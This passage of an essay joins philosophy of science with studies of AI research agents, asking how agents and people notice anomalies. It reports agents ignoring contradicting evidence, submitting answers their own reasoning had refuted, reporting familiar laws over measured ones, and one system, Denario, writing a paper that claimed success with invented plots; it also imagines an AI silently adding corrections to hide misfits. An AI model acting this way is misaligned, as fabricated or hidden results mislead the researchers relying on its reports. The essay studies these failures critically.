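|---|---|
| It is easy | 83% |
| It is equally likely to be easy or hard | 63% |
| It is hard | 52% |

If nobody had searched, the figure would have stayed at 50 per cent. So a century without a rival is poor evidence for the warmth theory if the bakers were too busy to look for one. Mayo's idea of severity applies here too, because a failed search is good evidence only if it would probably have found a rival had there been one.

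As Dawid and colleagues acknowledge, scientists may fail to find an alternative because the problem is hard. In the middle row, the bakers' failure raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50 to 63 per cent, exactly as much as it raises the probability that the theory is adequate. In other cases, failure could be stronger evidence that the problem is hard than that the theory is adequate, so scientists may have learned mainly that they are not clever enough to find an alternative.

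The second condition is less of a problem, since *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a version of the result without it. But nobody can observe how many alternatives exist, so people have to choose the starting probabilities. Tushar Menon argued that the support is significant only if those probabilities are contrived. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that plausible assumptions about a successful field are enough to make it significant. This is hard to settle in general because the amount of support depends on how good the search was. In the bakers' example, that alone determines whether the theory gains 2 points or 33.

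Data that support the theory can't show how many alternatives it has, because they would support an unconceived alternative equally well, as *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) points out. Dawid and his colleagues suggest looking at the record of similar theories. If scientists in a research programme often find theories whose predictions come true, there were probably few wrong theories they could have chosen by mistake. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) calls unconceived alternatives the obvious weakness of the no-alternatives argument, and holds that the argument provides little support for a theory without other arguments of this sort.

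From the 1980s, physicists trusted the general idea of the Higgs mechanism, by which particles acquire mass, because they knew of no other way to account for the data, though they did not trust any detailed version of it. They turned out to be right when the Large Hadron Collider found a Higgs particle in 2012. But Newton's law of gravity was wrong about Mercury's orbit, even though in 1890 it had a better record than any other theory in physics and generations of able mathematicians had produced no rival that did as well.

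## What AI research agents do with evidence against their hypotheses

Suppose the bakers hand their experiments to an AI system that bakes hundreds of test loaves a night and sends them a report each morning. If some dough rises in the cold cellar and the report leaves out that result, the bakers won't know about it and so can't decide whether to ignore it.

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running code or ordering a measurement, reads the result, and chooses the next action. When an agent does research, it is often the first reader of the data and sometimes the only one.

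### How often agents use what they find

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of AI agents on tasks from eight areas of science. Some tasks were routine workflows, such as simulating molecules by a known procedure. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example about which metals were dissolved in a liquid. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

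The researchers then examined a sample of traces, which are records of everything an agent wrote, did and received during a run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on. In a second pass, it linked these steps, for example connecting a piece of evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. Evidence counted as ignored if the agent collected it but no later step used it.

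Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 26%. In 71%, they never revised a hypothesis. They ignored evidence more often in routine workflows (82% of traces) than in hypothesis-driven tasks (60%). Ignoring evidence was not always serious, because every reply from a tool counted as evidence, even a list of files. But agents also left hypotheses untested in 63% of traces from the hypothesis-driven tasks, where testing mattered most.

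A trace counted towards the 68% if it contained even one unused result, so agents that collected more results had more chances to fail. Sonnet 4.5, which did best on the tasks and tended to use tools most, ignored evidence in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so it does not mean that agents gave up only a quarter of their refuted hypotheses.

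In some traces, agents dismiss contrary evidence with little justification. In one, Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a compound from its spectrum. Its candidate, isopropyl ester, should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but still submitted isopropyl ester as its answer. It blamed the simulated spectrum. The simulation's accuracy was an auxiliary assumption that the agent could reasonably doubt, but it did not check whether the simulation was wrong.

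### When the data contradict what a model has learned

Newer models do not always follow the data either. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, and two versions of GPT-5.6 on 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. Each question had a fixed set of answers and a data set that supported one of them. For each question, they made two altered versions of the data, one without the evidence for the right answer and one in which the evidence pointed to a different answer.

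For one question, the agent had to name the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line the blood vessels. Zhang and Li had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent reported that PECAM1 was missing but still gave it as the answer, calling it "the only option left".

The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. After Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, the agents said in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. When Zhang and Li reversed the evidence, the agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

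Keeping the original answer is sometimes reasonable, since a biologist whose data contradicted a well-known fact would probably suspect the data first. But in most of the runs that kept the answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict, so a reader of the report would not have known there was anything to check. The format also contributed to the unsupported answers, because it forced agents to choose. Agents gave the unsupported answer less than half as often when Zhang and Li added an option to say that the data were insufficient.

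Zhang and Li also replaced the gene names in ten of the tasks with meaningless codes. The agents then followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. So they could analyse the data, but when they could see the gene names they often answered from what they had learned in training. Answering from training usually gives the right answer, but not when accepted knowledge is wrong, which is when an anomaly matters.

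*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) reports a similar case, from a study that had graded only 22 of its 60 planned trials. The agents studied simulated worlds with slightly altered laws. In one, the drag on a moving object grew as the 1.6th power of its speed. One agent calculated a power of about 1.54 but reported the familiar law, with a power of 1, because it was simpler. The false law still passed a test on new data. But in another world, agents found the altered law of gravity in four trials out of five, so they do not always choose the familiar law.

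### Working with a model that cannot be right

Agents have a harder problem when every model they have is wrong. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) gave agents a plate of unknown material and a program that simulates how heat moves through it. The agents could design four more heating experiments. They then had to estimate three properties of the plate and give a range for each that they were 95% sure contained the true value.

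In some tasks the simulator left out real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate. In one example the simulator's best fit looked nearly perfect but gave a conductivity that was 12% too low. The remaining errors formed a pattern and were up to 25 times as large as the noise, so an agent could see that something was wrong without a better simulator.

The newest models differed greatly on the tasks with missing physics:

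| Model, at its default setting | Ranges that contained the true value | Runs that named the missing physics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 35% |

Fable and Astra succeeded by designing experiments in which the flawed simulator was accurate, rather than by giving very wide ranges. For instance, they heated the plate gently. Physicists use Newton's mechanics in much the same way, at speeds where its errors are too small to matter. An agent can do this without knowing exactly what is wrong. Even in runs where Astra did not name the missing physics, 82% of its ranges contained the true value.

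Most models could pick the right simulator from a list that included it, but failed to recognise when every simulator on the list was wrong. Only three tasks tested the second case, but the result fits Kuhn's view that comparing two theories is easier than judging one alone.

Telling the agents to give wider ranges did not help. Opus improved more than tenfold on the study's scoring rule at its highest settings, where it used 13 to 31 times as much reasoning. Older models and those with downloadable weights gained nothing from extra reasoning.

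### Anomalies that agents never look for

An agent can also miss an anomaly because it never takes the measurement that would reveal it. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol to find the equation behind some data. The true curve was smooth except for a narrow peak, which Cang had left out of the starting data. The peak covered 7% of the range, and each agent could choose 24 measurements. The chance that random measurements would hit the peak at least once is

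> 1 − 0.93²⁴ ≈ 82%

Sonnet measured inside the peak in 19 of 32 trials, and GPT-6.1-Sol in only one. GPT-6.1-Sol kept measuring where its best equations disagreed most, which is a standard way to decide between theories. But its equations were all smooth curves that agreed with one another at the peak, where they were all wrong. Feyerabend was right that a rival theory can lead to new tests, but it won't lead to the right one if it shares the accepted theory's mistake.

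Sonnet did much better once it had found the peak. In ten of a larger set of 64 trials, it measured at three or more places across the peak, and it found the right equation in all ten. In most of these, it got a striking result early enough to follow it up.

The agents in Cang's study knew they were looking for an equation. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, put 12 models in a simulated room of balls and boxes and only invited them to explore. The researchers altered one law of physics in each of 14 scenes, so that, for example, two balls floated upwards when they came close together. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law, with adequate experimental support, in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did.

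In one scene a ball unexpectedly began to move again. Astra postponed its planned test, investigated, and found the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and continued with its plan. Astra's success rate rose to 28.6% when the researchers told it that a law might have changed and gave it a clue, under a strict standard that required a report to state the law's conditions as well as its effect. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, warned agents that the laws might differ from our own, but the strongest still passed only about half of the simulated worlds. They consistently failed where they had to infer something hidden, such as unseen particles.

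Making agents more suspicious would not be enough. Yang and colleagues included a room with ordinary physics as a control, and 36% of the reports on it claimed altered laws that did not exist or gave explanations the evidence did not support.

### Whether AI ideas depart from accepted ones

An agent that notices a problem may still need a different idea to explain it. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses about puzzles taken from recent papers. They then invited the researchers behind 121,640 papers to judge ideas derived from their own work, and 6,749 did so.

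Models that answer without first reasoning step by step produced very similar ideas, while reasoning models produced more varied ones. The human authors rarely proposed null hypotheses, which state that one thing has no effect on another, and every model proposed them even less often. The authors were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, though they considered those ideas less novel.

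A null hypothesis is the simplest way to deny an accepted connection, but it does not provide a rival theory. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human hypotheses came from finished papers, whose authors may have known their results when they wrote the hypotheses, whereas the models were given only the puzzle and its background. Bao and colleagues also found that the share of papers reporting no null findings had been falling but rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing suggests that AI might be the cause but does not prove it.

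In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn little about when to give up a hypothesis because the published papers they are trained on mostly leave out failed experiments and abandoned ideas. They add that later training, which rewards answers people prefer, pushes models further towards consensus. This explanation is plausible, but they also argue that such shortcomings are inherent in how developers train and use current systems. Opus's improvement on the heat problem counts against the strongest version of that argument, because it came from more reasoning without any new training.

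### Tying beliefs to evidence

One proposed remedy is to make agents record why they changed their minds. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a protocol in which an agent gives each hypothesis a probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. The agent may call a hypothesis supported once its probability reaches 0.8, and refuted once it falls to 0.2.

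One test of the protocol used GPT-5.5 on questions about which crystal structures a computer model favours. An ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating a stated belief, while the agent with the protocol regularly revised its beliefs in response to evidence. This difference is partly built in, because only the agent with the protocol had a place to record beliefs. Each agent also ran only three times. The protocol made the reasoning easier to check, but the comparison does not show that it made the conclusions more accurate.

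No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was refuted. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that this may be because the agent judged these hypotheses well or because it did not test them severely enough.

The evidence of improved results is better for *EvoSCM* (2026), a system that expresses each hypothesis as an explicit model of causes and revises it as results arrive. It predicted more accurately than the agents it was compared with in three subject areas, and made better use of its experiments. Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that changing the software around a model can achieve much. In their study, differences in this software accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, against 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. But they compared only two simple designs, neither meant to improve the use of evidence.

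### Checking whether every candidate is wrong

Careful records do not help an AI research agent much if the right hypothesis is not among those it is considering. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, an early robot scientist that chose experiments to discriminate among competing hypotheses and then revised their probabilities. Unless such a system includes a catch-all hypothesis that none of the others is right, revising the probabilities cannot reveal that they are all wrong.

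Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, built and tested a way to detect this. Their program works with a class of models that have the same form but different numerical settings. It also proposes a change to that form and an experiment that should show whether the change is needed. After each result it calculates

> E = probability that the altered model gave the results / highest probability that any model in the current class can give them

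The program fixes the altered model's prediction before each result comes in but chooses the current class's best settings afterwards, which favours the current class. If one of the models in that class is true, the chance that E ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, however many experiments the program runs. A value that high is therefore good evidence that the whole class is wrong.

Ma and colleagues tested the program on 200 simulated systems whose true mechanism it could not express. It rejected its initial class of models in 92.5% of cases. In 88% it correctly reported that no model in its library was adequate, and in 5.5% it endorsed a false model. A method that used the same test but chose its alternative models and experiments separately detected the problem in 70% of cases, and one that spread its experiments evenly detected it in 42%.

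So a rival theory is still needed, but it can expose a false theory even if it is false itself, as long as it predicts the results much better. The program had also trained on 2,000 simulated systems, and surprises in a laboratory may be less like the systems it trained on.

A more modest approach gives one agent the job of looking for anomalies. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes an agent that searches for samples with an unexpected crystal structure, or with conductivity very different from that of chemically similar samples, and then suggests a cause. Comparing similar samples can reveal an anomaly even when no theory predicts an exact value.

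### Outside the simulations

Most of these studies use problems whose answers the researchers already know, because otherwise they could not count what the agents missed. *Into the Unknown* (2026) instead tested nine agents on unsolved scientific problems, and every submission was incomplete or fell short of the standard a scientist would expect. In the 64 of 105 submissions that the researchers inspected, agents often accepted results despite contrary evidence, or noted a failure and carried on without fixing it.

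Agents have similar trouble with real instruments. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026), agents prepared the fine metal tip of a microscope that can image single atoms. They completed the task, but when something unexpected happened, they recognised that it was abnormal and did not find the cause. Instead, they relied on explanations they had learned earlier, such as contamination. People mainly had to help in these cases.

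Working on a long project may make agents worse at judging evidence. *InquiTree* (2026) reports that agents were worse at spotting plausible but false results in the middle of a project than when researchers showed them the same results separately and asked whether they were valid.

Findings about particular models also go out of date quickly. On the heat problems with missing physics, Sonnet 4.5, the best performer in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, gave ranges that contained the true value 39% of the time. Fable 5.2, released a little over a year later, reached 99%.

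These studies mostly compare models with one another, so it is harder to tell how agents compare with people. Dunbar's molecular biologists followed up most of their unexpected results, as an agent should, but that doesn't show whether human scientists would have done better on the tasks given to the agents.

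## Whether people would notice anomalies in a theory supplied by AI

Even if an AI system reported every result, people could still miss an anomaly if the system had also supplied their theory. An AI-supplied theory is an empirical theory or predictive model that an AI system mainly produces and people then use. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, writes that the scientist's role can already shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. The worry about such theories runs as follows:

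1. To notice an anomaly, people have to know what the theory leads them to expect.
2. Some anomalies are visible only to people who have a rival theory.
3. People who receive a theory they did not build may have neither the right expectations nor a rival.
4. So they may go on using a false theory without noticing the facts that count against it.

People need little knowledge to meet the condition in the first premise. Anyone who owned a printed table of planetary positions in 1560 could see that Mars was not where the table predicted, without knowing what an epicycle was. To decide whether the theory is at fault, people also have to know which auxiliary assumptions went into the prediction.

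The second premise is true of some anomalies, but nobody knows how many. The best example is the coincidence between the outer planets and the sun, which hardly anyone found odd before Copernicus. But Newton and Dicke found similar coincidences in their own theories without a rival theory to compare them with.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the theory. Students have always received theories they did not build, and Kuhn thought they learned what to expect by working through solved problems. People could do the same with an AI-supplied theory that fits on a page, but not with a neural network of a hundred million numbers. They may also already have a rival theory in whatever they believed before, as long as someone still teaches it.

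### One loaf, three versions

Suppose an AI system gives the bakers a theory that predicts how high each loaf will rise. It predicts 10.0 ± 0.1 centimetres for one loaf, which measures 10.8. The gap is eight times the stated error, and anyone can find it by measuring the loaf with a ruler.

In the second version, the system compares its predictions with the loaves before it writes its report. When a loaf doesn't fit, it adds a correction term, such as one for a damp morning or one for flour that stood near the door. The report now gives 10.8 ± 0.1, and every loaf matches. The bakers can find the problem only by counting the corrections. Suppose the system adds one whenever a loaf misses by more than twice the stated error. If the theory and the error estimate are right, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, that should happen about twice in 40 loaves. Under the same assumptions,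 the probability of twelve or more corrections is less than one in a million. The bakers could also avoid the problem by making the system record its prediction before they bake, which would turn this version back into the first.

In the third version, the theory predicts every loaf correctly without corrections. For each kind of flour, it contains one number for how far the dough rises and another for how much weight the dough loses. The second is always the same fraction of the first, and the theory doesn't explain why. A brewer would see at once that a single gas lifts the dough and then partly escapes. A baker who has never heard of yeast could use the two numbers every day without seeing anything odd in them.

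Kuhn and his critics mostly disagree about what people do once they have noticed an anomaly like the first loaf. The tolerance claim implies that the bakers will put up with it, and the replacement claim implies that they will keep the theory until they have another. Kline would let them reject the theory now, if they are sure enough of the ruler. Laudan would not count the loaf against the theory until a rival had explained it. None of these views implies that the bakers would fail to notice the loaf.

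In the second version, the twelve corrections predict nothing new, which is a clear sign of a degenerating programme by Lakatos's test. They are also a symptom of crisis in Kuhn's sense, but Kuhn's scientists lose confidence because they have tried the repairs themselves and watched them fail. If an AI system makes the repairs, the theory can have the symptoms of a crisis while the people who use it remain confident in it.

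Only the third version bears on the recognition claim. A baker could still find the coincidence without a rival by listing the numbers that the theory leaves unexplained, much as Newton and Dicke did. But that works only if people can read the numbers in the theory. A large neural network might spread the same regularity over millions of values, and nobody would know where to look for it.

### Why proofs are different

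A mathematical proof does not raise these problems, because people can check it step by step without having another proof or theorem. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply, and produced a family of counterexamples. Mathematicians could see from these that the conjecture was false without needing a rival conjecture.

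People can recognise a failure just as directly. In *The Denario project*, Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) tried Denario, their system of AI agents for writing research papers, on an open problem in geometry. It produced five papers that looked like mathematics but contained no proofs. One introduced a new condition that was either trivially true or trivially false, depending on how one read it.

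Nobody can completely verify an empirical theory, because measurements cover only the cases that somebody has measured. A theory of bread that is right about 10,000 loaves may be wrong about the next one. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) distinguishes findings that people have verified from findings that they also understand. A proof covers every case at once, so people can completely verify it without understanding it. They still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted and, if they apply it to the world, that its assumptions hold there.

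### A network that predicted orbits

The closest thing to a real case is a study of planetary motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems. The simulations followed Newton's laws, but the network received only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (where 1 is a perfect fit) on solar systems outside its training data.

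Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further so that it gave the strength of the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. The right formula is Newton's:

> F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems led to five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was

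> F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

Three of the five, including this one, did not contain the distance. A simpler method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

Someone who didn't know Newton's law could not have seen this fault by looking at the predicted orbits. To find it, the researchers had to think of testing the network on forces, and they used Newton's law to calculate the correct answers. They acknowledge that their method works only if somebody first specifies the account of the world to test the network against. Here that account was Newton's law, which therefore served as a rival theory.

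Someone who did not know the law could have found part of the problem, because the five formulas contradict one another, which is suspicious whatever the correct formula is. But they would still have needed a reason to ask about forces. It would be more natural to test the network on very unusual solar systems, where its predictions might be visibly wrong, as in the first version of the loaf.

It is also debatable whether the network had a false theory of gravity or no theory of gravity, since Kepler's laws describe orbits very well without mentioning a force. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) followed up the study with simplified simulations and found networks of both a Keplerian and a Newtonian kind. When a network could use the previous 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly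 (R² of about 0.998). When it could use only two, they could read the force instead (R² of about 0.999). The network that fitted ellipses predicted orbits better because it was less sensitive to noise, so anyone choosing between the two by their predictions would have preferred the one that had not learned Newton's force.

Liu and colleagues also relied on knowing the answer. They tried a limit of two positions because in Newton's mechanics the next position depends only on the last two, and they point out that people can search a network for a quantity only if they know what to look for. However, people could have discovered one of the faults they found in the original network without Newton. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, which it did rather badly. People can recognise this fault without a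 theory of gravity because they already know that neighbouring places should be close together.

### Whether a second AI system would be a rival

A second AI system may produce much the same theory as the first, rather than a rival to it. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many copies of a neural network to predict the motion of simple physical systems, such as a pendulum or a weight on a spring. The copies had the same design and differed only in their random starting values. Each could build its theory from 172 mathematical terms. Different copies weighted the terms very differently, but their internal activity was so strongly correlated that Fu and colleagues concluded that they had learned the same theory.

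When the copies had learned only from the spring or the pendulum, more than 90 per cent of the theories resembled Hamiltonian mechanics, which is based on the sum of kinetic and potential energy. As the researchers added harder systems, the theories came to resemble Lagrangian mechanics, which is usually based on the difference between the two. The researchers admit that this is not very surprising, because they had described the systems in coordinates that suit the Lagrangian approach. Physicists also treat the two approaches as different ways of writing the same mechanics, so neither would help much to expose an error in the other.

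Some copies did learn false theories. One fitted the spring but failed on the pendulum, and another fitted both but failed on gravity. Both times, a new kind of data exposed the mistake, and no rival theory was needed.

Agreement between the other copies may only mean that they were right. Shared mistakes would be more worrying, and different language models often make them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models. On one set of questions, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

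*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three models' forecasts on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. If three forecasters are equally good and their errors have correlation r, then

> typical error of their average = typical error of one forecaster × √((1 + 2r) / 3)

For r = 0.77, the square root is 0.92, so averaging the three models removes only about 8 per cent of the error. For three people with a correlation of 0.2, averaging would remove about 32 per cent.

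*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. More hopefully, at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on about 14 per cent of the questions. Someone who wants rival theories from several AI systems should therefore look at the minority answers instead of counting votes.

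These tests show that a second system is not automatically an independent check, but they all used questions with known answers, so they don't show that two systems would overlook the same anomaly in a theory. Choosing systems that work differently may help, since *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds that estimates of how differently models produce their answers predict how often they fail together.

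Jeannot argues that shared mistakes could build up. In human science, different laboratories use different equipment and train their staff differently, so one often catches another's errors. If agents built on the same model propose the hypotheses, analyse the data and check the results, an initial bias may pass every check. The published result may then become training data for the next model.

### What people need to understand

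Jeannot also worries about theories that predict well but nobody can understand. Chess players trust a strong engine's move because the engine wins, even when grandmasters cannot explain the move. He argues that scientists could no longer debate such theories, extend them or "know when they break". He fears that the skill to do so would also disappear, because an institution has less reason to train a doctoral student if a machine can do the student's three years of work in a few hours.

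Heidari and Mohseni make a similar case on the assumption that AI is already better than people at the main tasks of science. They think a scientific community must be able to explain a claim, challenge and reject it, and keep the necessary skills without depending on one AI system. Even a very accurate system may become unreliable in a new area, and people can't confirm that it is still reliable if every check relies on the system itself.

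One objection is that scientists have always depended on experts. Few physicists can derive all the results their instruments rely on. Heidari and Mohseni reply that in such cases somebody in the community understands the results, and colleagues can question that person. They cannot do this if nobody understands an AI-supplied theory.

These arguments are about what could happen, and Jeannot's claim about knowing when a theory breaks is too broad. People can see that a prediction has failed without understanding the theory, as long as they get the prediction and the measurement separately. Heidari and Mohseni mention that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works. Those doctors could still tell when a patient woke up during an operation. Understanding matters more in the second version of the loaf example, where somebody has to judge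 whether a correction for damp mornings makes sense, and in the third, where somebody has to know what the theory assumes.

### Cheap rivals

AI may also make the problem easier to solve by making rival theories cheap to produce. Denario produces a paper in about 30 minutes for about $4, so a thousand attempts at a rival theory would cost roughly $4,000. Experts judged its papers to be about as good as what a capable undergraduate or new graduate student could produce in weeks or months.

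Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues suggest that language models may be "the ultimate Feyerabendian agents". Such models can revive forgotten ideas, find analogies between distant fields and ignore the usual rules of method, roughly as Feyerabend wanted scientists to do. At the researchers' request, for example, Denario used a technique from quantum physics to analyse how clumps of dark matter merge. The method worked well, though a much simpler one did slightly better.

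They also describe the opposite danger, "perpetual normal science". AI systems learn from similar collections of published work, so they may mostly extend accepted theories. Later systems will then learn from the resulting papers. Denario had difficulty proposing new research questions.

The AI can also invent evidence. When it repeatedly failed to compute the structures of some ring-shaped molecules, it wrote a paper that reported success and included plots of results. The researchers could not find the solutions, and the code lacked the part that should have calculated them. They saw this only once. Still, a rival theory supported by invented data is worse than no rival, because it could make people give up a good theory.

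Still, there is more reason for hope than these failures suggest. A rival theory can help expose a false theory even if the rival is also false, and AI systems might quickly do the kind of work that physicists spent decades doing on the kinetic theory. People could also ask for a theory that denies a particular assumption, which is a better way to get a real alternative than running the same system again.

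The difficult part would then be deciding which rivals to test, because the bakers could not bake enough loaves to test a thousand theories. They could find where each theory disagrees most with the accepted one and start with the disagreements that one loaf could settle. Somebody would also have to look at the results, since AI agents often ignore evidence they have collected.

### A test of what people notice

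Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people notice anomalies in a theory supplied by an AI system. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how people and AI agents work together in science, and sorts it by whether the work involves solving puzzles, evaluating anomalies or exploring new paradigms. It finds that evaluations often measure whether a system completed its task or gave the right output, and recommends that they also examine where claims come from and whether disagreements survive. The survey is not exhaustive, so it may have missed a direct test.

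Researchers could test this in a simulated world whose laws they have invented, so that no participant already knows them. They would use an AI system to prepare a theory of this world and plant three faults in it, one for each version of the loaf: a failed prediction, a series of corrections and an unexplained coincidence. Half of the participants would help to build the theory from early data, and the other half would receive it finished. Within each half, some would also learn a rival theory that explains the coincidence, while the others would spend the same time reading something irrelevant. Everyone would then get the same data and records, and list whatever the theory gets wrong or leaves unexplained.

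Some participants should receive a theory without planted faults, because seeing a rival theory might make people more suspicious of everything. If 20 per cent of people notice the coincidence without a rival and 40 per cent notice it with one, the study would need about 80 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

If the recognition claim is right, people who know the rival theory should list the coincidence much more often than people who don't, but should list the failed prediction only a little more often. If Jeannot, Heidari and Mohseni are right about understanding, people who helped to build the theory should be better at spotting the needless corrections. If people who were given the finished theory and no rival find all three faults as often as everyone else, there is much less reason to worry that people would miss anomalies in a theory supplied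 by AI.
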